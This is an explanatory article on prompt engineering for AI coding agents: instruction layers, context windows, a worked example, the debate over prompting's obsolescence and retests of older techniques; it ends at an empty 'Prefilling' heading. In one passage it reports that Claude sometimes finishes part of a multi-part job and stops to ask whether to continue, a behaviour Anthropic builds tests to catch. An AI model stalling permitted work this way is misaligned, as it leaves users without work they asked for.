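# Prompt engineering for AI agents: long instruction documents, emphasis, and whether prompting still matters

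## What an agent's instructions consist of

Prompt engineering is the design and testing of the text a language model receives, to get better results. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its *prompt* is everything it takes in before it responds, whoever wrote it. In the first years of chatbots, the prompt was mostly a question someone typed. Much of the work has since moved to *agents*, which are models that repeatedly call tools, such as a file editor or a web search, and read the results until the task is complete. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and fix software. Developers steer these agents with standing written instructions, which can run to thousands of words.

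Engineers call the software around the model the *harness*. It assembles the prompt, runs the tools and keeps the loop going. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The model retains nothing between calls, so the prompt must include every instruction that still applies, in every round.

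### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens* (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. In English, four tokens make roughly three words. The *context window* is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Bolin points out that this limit covers the model's output as well as its input. Anthropic lists a window of 1 million tokens for its current models in Claude Code.

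Agents can fill even a window of that size because every tool result stays in the prompt. Near the limit, the harness *compacts* the conversation by replacing the history with a much shorter summary. The summary may omit an instruction that the user typed in passing an hour earlier.

Saving space also matters long before the window is full. A model relates every token in the window to every other, so 1,000 tokens make a million pairs and 100,000 tokens make ten billion. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as an "attention budget" that each added token draws on, with recall becoming less accurate as the text gets longer.

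### The layers of the prompt

The text in an agent's context window comes from several authors and arrives at different times. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) lists seven ways to instruct that product, which differ in when the text loads, whether it persists through a long session and how much authority it carries. Most agents have the layers below, in roughly this order.

The **system prompt** holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before anything the user writes. Anthropic writes Claude Code's system prompt, and a company that builds its own agent writes its own. A system prompt can be a single sentence, such as "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python," an example from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Products usually need a longer one. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated Claude Code session with illustrative figures,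 allots 4,200 tokens to the system prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Claude Code's actual system prompt was cut by over 80% for models such as Claude Opus 5.

**Tool descriptions** also load at the start. Each gives the tool's name, a line or two on what it does and the parameters it accepts. The harness's developers write the descriptions for built-in tools, and outside suppliers write them for their own tools, which usually connect through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. These descriptions work as instructions because the model has little other information to use when it selects a tool.

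The next part is the **instruction file**, a text file that the agent reads when it works in a project. The project's maintainers write it, and it typically contains build commands, coding conventions and warnings about the project's quirks. Claude Code's version is CLAUDE.md. The common format across products is AGENTS.md, which OpenAI contributed to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with Anthropic and Block. According to the format's website, *AGENTS.md*, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The format is ordinary Markdown with no required headings. A large project can have many instruction files, one for each part of the code. OpenAI's main repository had 88 when the site's maintainers counted.

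Harnesses differ in how they combine these files. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex starts with the user's personal file, then works down from the project's top folder to the current one. It takes at most one file from each folder and joins them in that order. By default, it stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, or about five thousand words. Claude Code uses a similar order but loads files from folders below the current one only when the agent works with something in them. Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines.

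Both products deliver the instruction file as a user message, after the system prompt. OpenAI's interface gives each piece of text a role that indicates how much weight the text should have. The roles, in descending order of weight, are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output). A project's AGENTS.md therefore ranks below the harness's instructions.

**Skills** are folders of instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) sets out the format, in which each folder contains a SKILL.md file that begins with a name and a description. At startup the harness loads only those two items for each skill. If the description fits the task, the agent opens the rest of SKILL.md, which can point to further files to open if needed. Anthropic calls this *progressive disclosure*. In a library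 of fifty skills, each one takes up only a few lines until the agent uses it. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes the same arrangement in Codex, and Claude Code now applies the principle to outside tools, listing their names at the start and fetching a tool's full definition when the agent needs it.

**Memory** is the layer the agent writes for itself. In Claude Code, it consists of notes from earlier sessions, such as a correction the user made last week. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index file, whichever is less, and leaves the detailed notes on disk until the agent opens them.

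The **user's request** comes after all these layers. In Anthropic's simulated session, the earlier layers total about 7,900 tokens, while the request, to fix a login bug, takes 45. This may be why some writers use "prompt" to mean only the user's message, as Anthropic does in its report of the cut to Claude Code's system prompt.

**Tool results** come last, and more are added throughout the session. They include the contents of source files, error messages, search results and web pages. Most of this text wasn't written to instruct an agent, but it is soon longer than the instructions. In the simulated session, four source files add 6,900 tokens before the agent has changed a line.

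### Text, not code

The lines in an instruction file become tokens in the model's context window, and the model uses all the tokens in the window to compute how probable each possible next token is. Unlike a line of code, which a computer executes the same way every time, an instruction only changes these probabilities. The sentence "run the tests before finishing" makes a call to the test command much more probable at the right moment, but nothing in the model checks that the agent makes the call. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance.

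When a rule must hold every time, developers enforce it in code. In Claude Code, a *hook* is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after every file edit, regardless of what the model produces. A permission setting can block an action outright.

Models follow instructions because developers train them to. In the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict text. Given "Fix the calendar bug", it might well continue with another to-do item, since sentences like that often appear in lists. Developers then train it on many examples of instructions with good responses. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, people or automatic checks score them, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Responses that follow the instructions tend to score well, so the model develops a strong tendency to follow instructions,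 sometimes literally. Anthropic warns in *Prompting best practices* that when a user asks Claude to "suggest some changes", it will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted the changes made.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a booking service for restaurants and uses a coding agent with this system prompt:

```
You are a coding agent working in the user's repository.
Change only what the task requires, and match the surrounding code.
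When you finish, report what you changed and which tests you ran.
```

The project has a ten-line AGENTS.md, shown here with line numbers:

```
 1  # Booking service
 2  Run all commands from services/booking.
 3  To run one test file: make test FILE=tests/<name>.py
 4  Before finishing, run the whole suite: make test
 5  Never call pytest directly; make test also starts the test database.
 6  Store all times in UTC. Convert to local time only in views/.
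 7  Do not edit client/generated/; make client builds it from schema.yaml.
 8  After changing schema.yaml, run make client.
 9  Ask before adding a dependency.
10  Add a line to CHANGELOG.md for every bug fix.
```

The only skill, `regression-test`, has the description "How to write a test that reproduces a bug. Use when fixing a bug." Its SKILL.md has three steps: write a test that fails because of the bug, run it to confirm the failure, then fix the bug and check that the test passes. A second file in the folder, `sample-data.md`, explains how to create fake bookings.

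A user types, "Late bookings show up on the wrong day in the calendar. Please fix it." The cause is a time-zone error. A table booked in New York for 9 p.m. on July 3 is stored as 1 a.m. on July 4 in UTC, the world reference time, and the calendar page shows the UTC date. A successful run might go like this.

| What the agent does | Text that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Opens the `regression-test` skill | The skill's description, in the prompt from the start |
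| Reads `views/calendar.py` and finds the error | The user's request; the description of the file-reading tool |
| Opens `sample-data.md` and writes a test with a 9 p.m. booking | Step 1 of the skill |
| Runs `make test FILE=tests/test_calendar.py` in `services/booking` | Step 2 of the skill; lines 2, 3 and 5 |
| Converts the time in `views/calendar.py` and leaves the stored times alone | The failed test's output; line 6 |
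| Runs `make test` | Line 4; step 3 of the skill |
| Adds an entry to the changelog | Line 10 |
| Reports the change and the tests | The last sentence of the system prompt |

*Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) recommends testing each line by whether knowing it would change what the agent does. Line 5 passes this test because a competent Python programmer new to this project would probably call `pytest`, the usual test program, which would be a mistake here. Lines 7 to 9 changed nothing in this task but used tokens in every round.

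The same example can illustrate three terms that researchers and developers use when testing prompts. If the agent had forgotten the changelog, it would have satisfied eight of the nine instructions in the file, an *adherence rate* of 89%. (Three of those eight did not apply to this task, so a stricter count would give five out of six, or 83%.) To find out whether line 5 is needed, a developer could delete it, run the same tasks again and count the direct calls to `pytest`. Removing one part of a prompt to see its effect is called an *ablation*. *Overtriggering* is applying an instruction or using a tool where nobody wanted it, for example if the agent opened the `regression-test` skill when asked to correct a spelling mistake in a comment.

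The user's request is also *underspecified*, meaning it leaves open a choice that affects whether the result is right. A customer in Los Angeles may book a table in New York, and neither the request nor line 6 determines whether the calendar should show Los Angeles or New York time. The agent can ask or guess. How long it reasons first depends partly on the *effort setting*, a parameter that the developer or user sets outside the prompt.

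### Prompt engineering and context engineering

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* distinguishes prompt engineering from *context engineering*. Prompt engineering means writing and organizing instructions. Context engineering means choosing everything that enters the context window, including tool results, memory and conversation history, and the harness has to make that choice again each time it calls the model. Anthropic describes the goal as finding the "smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that makes the desired outcome likely. It adds that this set need not be short, because the agent still needs enough information at the start to behave as its developers intend.

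In the booking service, rewording line 5 so that the agent stops calling `pytest` would be prompt engineering. Deciding when to load lines 7 and 8 would be context engineering, since they matter only to someone working on the schema or the generated client. In Claude Code, a team can move such lines, unchanged, into a separate rule that loads when the agent opens a matching file. An agent fixing the calendar would then never load them.

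## The claim that prompt engineering is becoming obsolete

Executives and commentators have predicted the end of prompt engineering since at least 2022. They have meant at least four different things by this, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Four claims under one slogan

**Special wordings no longer help.** Early users traded phrases that seemed to improve a chatbot's answers, such as telling the model it was an expert, offering it $20 or threatening to unplug it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, thinks searching for such phrases is a waste of time. Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important* quotes him saying that everyone wants "the one weird trick" and that there isn't one. To test this, a researcher would run the same tasks many times on a current model, with and without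 a given phrase. If the results differ no more than they ordinarily do between runs, the claim holds for that phrase. A consistent gain or loss from rewording that keeps the same meaning would count against the claim.

**Step-by-step process instructions no longer help.** Many prompts used to spell out how the model should reason. Imran Khan, an independent researcher, argues in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) that once a model is capable enough, such instructions interfere with reasoning patterns it has already learned. A rule-based template that had helped GPT-4o with math gave GPT-5 no advantage. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) found a similar decline in benefit for newer GPT models but not for the Chinese Qwen models, which still gained a lot from some of these techniques.

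The right comparison is between a prompt with only the goal and the facts, and the same prompt with a procedure added. But some procedures also contain facts. "Find the cause before you fix the bug" gives a capable model no new information, whereas "Ask before adding a dependency", from the booking service's AGENTS.md, records a decision by the maintainers that the model couldn't infer by reasoning. Tests of reasoning templates on math problems don't show whether instructions of this second kind are useful.

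The strongest version of the claim is that no deliberate prompt design helps, and few people defend it outright. Su (2026) comes close in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, writing that AI became smart enough to produce useful code without deft prompting. If the strongest version were true, an offhand request would work as well as a designed prompt even with the system prompt, instruction files and skills removed, because people designed those too. A single careful ablation in which a current model does worse without some piece of text would refute it. Su's version is harder to refute, since "useful" code may still be worse than the code a better prompt would have produced.

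**The job of prompt engineer is disappearing.** Job advertisements and payrolls can show whether this claim is true, provided someone checks whether the same work continues under other titles. The answer is weak evidence of whether prompts matter. USC's *Taming the Genie* (2025) compares the prompt engineer to the internet researcher of the 1990s, a specialist who mastered early search engines and searched for other people. Few employers needed that specialist once most people could do their own searches, but people still used search engines.

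If no deliberate design helps, then special wordings and process instructions can't help either. But the reverse doesn't follow, because a developer can drop both and still spend a day writing down what a project requires.

### The forecasts and what became of them

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2022, "I don't think we'll be doing prompt engineering in five years," according to Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*. Altman expected people to tell a computer what they wanted, in text or speech, and have it done. Much of that has happened, but his prediction that prompt engineering would be gone by 2027 looks unlikely to come true, at least for companies that build agents. OpenAI still publishes prompting advice for its models, including GPT-5.6. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Anthropic's Claude Code, told the programmer Simon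 Willison that a designated owner must approve every change to the product's system prompt (Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

Altman has also praised prompt engineering. *AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future*, Acar's 2023 Harvard Business Review essay, quotes him calling it "amazingly high-leveraged". In April 2025, Altman cited it as an example of a new kind of job that people would have struggled to imagine decades ago.

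Robin Li, who runs the Chinese technology company Baidu, predicted the opposite in 2023. He forecast that half of all jobs would involve prompt engineering within ten years, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *How Large Models Are Redefining AI and Shaping the Next Industrial Revolution*.

At the height of the hype in 2023, Anthropic advertised a prompt engineering post at up to $335,000, and searches for the title on the job site Indeed rose from 2 to 144 per million in three months, according to Stetskov (2026) in *Nobody Remembers the Last Future*. Searches peaked that April and later settled at 20 to 30 per million. Two years after the peak, the Wall Street Journal called the job "basically obsolete". Crouse (2025), in *Forget Prompt Engineering*, reports that companies were looking for other kinds of AI specialists and training staff in every role to use AI tools. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest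 Job of the Year Goes Cold* reports that when Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering, prompt engineer came second from last.

These figures measure what job seekers looked for and what firms planned, not the number of jobs. Januschewsky (2026), in *Ist Prompt Engineering tot?*, found three estimates of the fall in job advertisements, roughly 30%, 40% and 79%, all from blogs whose methods he couldn't check. It is fairly clear that advertisements fell, but not by how much. The job title may never have been common. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, told Fore that it hadn't taken off as people hoped, although the skill was still worth having. Malcolm Frank, who runs the company TalentGenius, said in remarks quoted by TechSpot that prompt engineering had "turned from a job into a task". If so, the change that ended the job title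 also makes Li's forecast more plausible.

Other arguments that prompt engineering was obsolete were technical. Von Csefalvay (2023), in *Prompt Engineering*, called the practice obsolete before it had taken off, because agents and chains of queries would replace the single perfect prompt. Agents did take over much of the work, but they use system prompts, instruction files and skills. In March 2024, IEEE Spectrum declared prompt engineering dead after two researchers at VMware let models optimize their own prompts. As Januschewsky recounts, the resulting prompts nearly always beat the best handwritten one and took hours instead of days to produce. This is evidence that software can be better than people at finding a good prompt, but also that the choice of prompt still affected the results.

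Since then, replacement terms have appeared faster. "Context engineering" caught on in June 2025 as the more mature successor to prompt engineering, and "loop engineering" followed in June 2026. Six weeks later a developer posted, at least half joking, that graph engineering had replaced loop engineering. Stetskov, who assembled this history, thinks the industry forgets each term as soon as the next one starts to sell.

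Cherny's remarks during 2026 clarify what changed. In February, he said Anthropic was still hiring developers because "someone has to prompt the Claudes" (posted by Willison, 2026). By June, he had stopped prompting Claude himself. "Claude writes the prompt," he said in an interview (quoted in Business Today, 2026). In July, he said the skill was now "less about prompt engineering" and more about setting a hard task and giving Claude a way to check its work. But he added that when Claude struggles, the user should fix that with better prompting, a skill or more context.

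A *loop* here is a system that prompts the agent in place of a person, for example by having it sort through new bug reports every morning. In *Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) thinks this may be the future, but he calls himself skeptical and warns about how many tokens loops can use. In The Peterman Post's *How Anthropic Builds And How Engineering Will Change Soon*, Shihipar says his colleagues who run many loops spend a lot of time making sure the skills their agents use are good. They type fewer requests, but someone still has to write good standing instructions.

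### The argument from capable models

The case for the strongest claim, that no deliberate design helps, has three premises:

1. Capable models infer what the user intends.
2. Nobody needs to write down what the model can infer.
3. What the model can't infer is little, or the model will ask about it.

The first has considerable support. Wu told Willison that Anthropic works on aligning Claude with a user's intent even when the user expresses it "in a fuzzy way", and trains it to make good assumptions. An agent also has more information than a chatbot because it can, for instance, read the code and see that every stored time is in UTC. But when the surroundings give no clue, a model infers what people usually want. Force Multipliers' *Prompt engineering is far from dead* compares this to sending someone to buy you a book. Without any cues about your taste, they'll probably pick something from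 the staff recommendations. A more capable model is better at guessing what the typical user wants, but it still has no information about this particular user. Wu herself advises users to be as specific as they can.

The second premise has practical appeal because an unnecessary line can do harm. When Wu's team reviewed Claude Code's system prompt, they found instructions that were right about 90% of the time and misleading the rest. But a model that can infer something won't necessarily do so on every run. Suppose an agent works out the correct test command in 95 runs out of 100. In a product that runs a million times a day, one short line could prevent 50,000 failures a day. The choice of model also matters. Anthropic gives the shorter system prompt only to its most capable models, and the older ones still get the full text. A team that sends easy tasks to a cheaper model therefore has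 to write for that model.

People can also review written instructions. In May 2025, one unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring review of changes. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) points out that programmers have long done the same with code.

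The third premise is the weakest. Much of what an agent needs is in neither the request nor the code:

- **Private preferences.** The restaurant may want its bookings sorted by table instead of by time.
- **Permissions.** An agent that is able to add a dependency, or delete old bookings, can't tell from that ability whether it may.
- **Local facts.** One large customer might still use software that breaks if the date format changes, and perhaps only the sales team knows.

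Asking questions would solve some of this, but only if the model notices the gap and someone is there to answer. An agent working overnight must wait or guess. Developers also have a reason to discourage questions. According to Wu, users really dislike it when Claude finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue, so her team is building tests to catch that behavior. A model trained not to ask needless questions might also skip some necessary ones.

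### Shihipar's unknowns

Even when the agent asks, the user may not have an answer. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (July 2026), Shihipar compares the prompt, skills and other context to a map, and the code and the real world to the territory. He calls the differences between them *unknowns*. Whenever Claude encounters one, it has to guess what he wants, and longer tasks contain more of them. He writes that Fable 5 is the first model whose quality of work depends on his ability to clarify these unknowns.

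He sorts them into four kinds, shown here with examples from the calendar bug in the booking service.

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | What the user has put in the prompt | Late bookings appear on the wrong day |
| Known unknowns | Questions the user knows are still open | Whether to email customers who saw the wrong date |
| Unknown knowns | What the user finds too obvious to write down but would recognize | Waiters read the calendar on a phone, so the page must stay simple |
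| Unknown unknowns | What the user hasn't considered | On the night the clocks go back, 1:30 a.m. happens twice |

Longer instructions don't automatically help. Shihipar writes that Claude will follow overly specific instructions even when it should change course, and will fall back on industry practice that may not suit the task when instructions are too vague. He has Claude help find the gaps. Before the work starts, he asks it for a "blind spot pass" over an unfamiliar part of the code, or has it interview him one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the design. For matters of taste, he asks for several rough versions to react to. During the work, Claude keeps a file of where it had to depart from the plan.

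This is one engineer's experience with his employer's product, and he doesn't compare results with and without these methods. But if he is right, the third premise fails for large tasks. The missing information is substantial, and the model asks the useful questions partly because the user told it to. In the Peterman interview, he says Claude can probably complete a ticket that amounts to a full specification, but that in practice people "haven't figured out what they really want". A one-sentence request then leads to repeated corrections.

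Prompt engineering is shrinking if the term covers only phrasing, but not if it includes deliberately working on what the prompt says. Acar argued in 2023 that the lasting skill would be "problem formulation" (quoted in Living on the Real World). Lema (2026), in *Prompt Engineering Isn't Dead. Your Requirements Just Got Promoted*, says that managing the model is dead and that stating your own requirements matters more than ever. Shihipar still calls this kind of work prompting, and expects it to remain "an incredibly high-leverage skill, like writing or public speaking" (quoted in Force Multipliers).

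Several researchers reject the claim that prompt engineering is becoming obsolete. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls it a mistake to declare prompt engineering dead, since the quality of a prompt still determines the quality of an answer when a person asks a model a single question. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* argues that people should now engineer a whole system built on prompts, with versions and reviews. Even Khan, whose title announces the end of prompt engineering, recommends testing prompts on the exact model that will use them and keeping separate versions for models of different ability, which is more prompt engineering than most people do.

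Benjamin Verbeek, an engineer at the app-building company Lovable, spent a holiday break rewriting its system prompt. In a post quoted in Force Multipliers, he said the rewrite made the product 4% faster and better at design, and cut the company's model costs by $20 million a year. He gave no details of the test in the post, but if the figures are even roughly right, careful prompt design was still worth a lot of money to Lovable.

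### Shorter prompts or longer ones

Both sides point to the same improvement in the models, which is that they follow instructions more closely than they used to.

Wu and Shihipar treat models' faithfulness to instructions as a reason to write less. Shihipar told Willison that a "do not do this" instruction influences Claude very strongly and causes confusion when a skill or the user later asks for the opposite. When a model follows instructions more faithfully, a slightly wrong line can do more damage, and there is less reason to repeat a correct one. This is part of the reasoning behind the 80% cut to Claude Code's system prompt.

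The same improvement can justify much longer prompts. If a model can satisfy hundreds of instructions at once, a developer can give it hundreds of preferences, permissions and local facts that an earlier model would have lost track of. Shihipar's remark about the complete ticket supports this view, as does his description of Claude Code's workflows, in which Claude directs many other agents and gives each one "a very detailed prompt".

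The two positions are compatible if they concern different text, since general advice can shrink while facts about the project grow. But each added fact also competes with the other instructions for the model's attention. With enough instructions, the model will start to miss some, and a developer who doesn't know whether that happens at fifty or five thousand can't tell how much project knowledge to put in the prompt.

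## Older prompting techniques retested on newer models

Many prompts still contain techniques developed for the models of 2022 and 2023. Four became standard advice: asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving the model an expert role, showing it worked examples, and writing the first words of its answer (*prefilling*). Newer models often reason step by step without being asked. Expert roles change the style of an answer more than its accuracy, and examples help with some tasks and hurt others. Anthropic's newer models no longer accept prefilled answers.

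### Telling an effect from chance

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single comparison between two prompts proves little. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, measured this variation. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts. The standard prompt told the model how to format its answer, and the second left out that instruction. The third opened with "Please answer" and the fourth with "I order you to answer".

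The score depended heavily on the definition of success. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's score fell by 18 percentage points when the researchers required a correct answer in all 100 runs instead of a majority. Removing the format instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 9 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12 under the strict standard, but made no significant difference to either model under the majority standard. The format instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without helping the models solve many more questions.

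The polite and commanding prompts scored about the same overall, but on individual questions, switching between them changed GPT-4o's success rate by up to 60 percentage points in either direction. Someone who tries both wordings on one question can therefore find a large, repeatable difference that disappears on the next question, which may be how many popular prompting tips started.

### Step-by-step reasoning

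A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so if it answers a long problem immediately, it can do little computation to work out the intermediate results. Writing those results down first lets the model use them when it computes later tokens. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that models of this kind need written steps to solve problems in which each step depends on the one before.

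Researchers call this *chain-of-thought* prompting. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed models a few worked solutions that included the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" produced much of the benefit by itself. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that sentence often helped less than examples written for the task, and chain-of-thought prompting worked only in models that were large enough.

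OpenAI then moved the technique into training. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1, released in September 2024, as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick. *Reasoning models* like o1 write out their reasoning before they answer, whether or not the user asks for it. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI told users of these models to avoid the phrase "think step by step".

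Models can learn some of this habit without being full reasoning models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Mathstral, unlike Llama, was trained specifically for mathematical reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, averaged over ten runs.

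| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The sentence added 14 points for Llama, which sometimes gave an answer first and then a justification for it. It added only about 2 points for the other two models, which usually wrote out their steps anyway.

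### The Prompting Inversion

Elaborate reasoning instructions can lose their value sooner than simpler ones. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan compared three prompts on GSM8K. The first contained only the problem, and the second also asked the model to think step by step. The third, which he called "Sculpting", told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", that it must show every step, and that it must not use common sense or any knowledge from outside the problem.

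| Model and number of problems | Problem only | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan calls the change between GPT-4o and GPT-5 the Prompting Inversion. He argues that the rules stopped GPT-4o from making unjustified assumptions but caused GPT-5 to read ordinary English too literally. For instance, a strict reader might take "two times older" to mean three times the age.

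"Inversion" is a little too strong, because on GPT-5 Sculpting's rules scored the same as no instructions and lower only than the plain request for steps. Sculpting also asks for steps, so its other rules apparently canceled a gain of about two points.

The evidence is also weaker for the older model than for the newer one. Sculpting's lead on GPT-4o was four problems out of 100, and two equally good prompts would differ by that much at least one time in eight. The gap of 31 problems on GPT-5 is much harder to attribute to luck. But Khan ran each problem only once, and some of the transcripts he prints don't match the answers he reports. He also dates his GPT-5 version to October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

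Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly on a 2026 model, and related tests have had mixed results. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that step-by-step prompting helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task but hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller GPT-5-mini. With the prompt, GPT-5-mini gave up or asked for clarification more often. The GPT-5 results are the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models simply needed less guidance.

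A constraint can also help larger models more than smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked at 96 problems on which large models did worse than small ones. Telling the models to be brief raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points, from about 40%, and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3 points. The paper suggests that the large models had been reaching correct answers and then abandoning them as they wrote more. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary problems, since the large models did unusually badly on these.

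One possible explanation for these results is that a constraint helps when it prevents a mistake the model tends to make. Khan's rules addressed mistakes that GPT-4o made and GPT-5 mostly didn't, while the brevity instruction addressed a fault of the larger models. If so, a developer would need to look at a model's errors before adding a rule, because the model's general ability doesn't determine which rules it needs.

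For current Claude models, Anthropic recommends asking for step-by-step reasoning only as a fallback, when the model's built-in thinking is off. Some of these models may decline to write out their reasoning in the answer. When thinking is on, Anthropic says a general request to "think thoroughly" often works better than a plan written by a person.

### Expert roles

A role prompt tells the model who to be, as in "You are an experienced cardiologist". Users hoped the model would then write what an expert would write, instead of an average answer. By June 2023, a popular guide on Reddit included "Act as a {role}".

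The early evidence that roles improve performance was weaker than the technique's popularity suggested. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found 21 papers that used roles for this purpose. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some didn't test the models without a role for comparison. The researchers then ran their own test of nine open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) on 27 sets of questions about facts, logic and math.

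Expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the question sets, depending on the model and the type of role. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of the sets when its role matched the subject of each question fairly closely. With very narrow roles, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the sets and improved on only half as many. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, were riskier and lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

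*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. A model learns most of its facts in the first stage of training, and learns tone, format and when to refuse in later stages. Giving the model a role can strengthen what it learned in the later stages, but it adds no facts and may interfere with recalling the facts the model already knows.

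Their tests of six open models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, mostly fit this account. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short expert role and to 66.3% with a long one. On written tasks scored out of ten, an expert role raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered the coding score by the same amount. On one test of attempted misuse, a "Safety Monitor" role raised a model's refusal rate from 53% to 71%.

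Roles also change open-ended advice. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average grade barely changed, from 4.39 without a role to 4.38 with a role that software had chosen to fit the question. But the role raised the grade for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the grade for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Roles helped slightly when people wanted advice, particularly about medicine and psychology, and hurt when they wanted an explanation. The answers with roles were longer and had more caveats and technical terms, which an AI grader may mistake for expertise.

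Anthropic still recommends giving Claude a role to focus its "behavior and tone". That is compatible with these studies, although none of them tested a leading 2026 model. An agent's role line often also contains factual information. "You are a coding agent working in the user's repository", from the booking service's system prompt, specifies the model's environment and the kind of work involved, and adding "world-class" would provide no further information.

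### Worked examples

Before developers trained models to follow instructions, examples were often the clearest way to specify a task. If a prompt contained three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the most likely continuation was the French translation of the fourth. Examples also showed the model the required format and, in chain-of-thought prompting, how to reason.

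A model that already understands the task gains less from examples, and it may copy things from them that the developer didn't intend. In the GSM8K test by Pushkin and colleagues, human-written solutions lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points. Replacing them with solutions Mathstral had written itself eliminated nearly all of the loss, so the content of the problems was not the cause. The researchers think imitating someone else's style distracted the model from the math. They chose examples at random, so carefully selected ones might have done better.

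*Beyond Poetry* (2026) found a similar difference on a creative task, writing *maqamat*, a classical Arabic form of rhymed prose. Examples improved GPT-4o's work more than any other kind of prompt did, while GPT-5.4-mini performed about the same with or without them. Weaker open models tended to do worse with examples or detailed rules.

Anthropic's advice about examples seems contradictory. Its general guide calls them "one of the most reliable ways" to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. But Shihipar told Willison that removing examples was "extremely helpful" when Anthropic shortened Claude Code's system prompt, because Claude was more creative than the examples. Willison, who often tells people to use examples, said this broke his understanding of prompting a little, and Shihipar was also surprised.

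The advice is consistent if examples narrow what a model produces. Narrowing is useful when every output should look alike. In the booking service, one sample entry for CHANGELOG.md would show the date format, tense and length more efficiently than a paragraph of rules. A sample bug investigation could do harm, because the agent might follow the same path when the next bug has a different cause. Claude Code's system prompt applies to millions of different tasks, so its examples are unusually likely to be wrong for any given task.

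The general guide also covers more models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, while Shihipar was describing a prompt for Anthropic's most capable models. The guide recommends varied examples so that Claude doesn't pick up "unintended patterns", which is a milder version of the same concern.

### Prefilling

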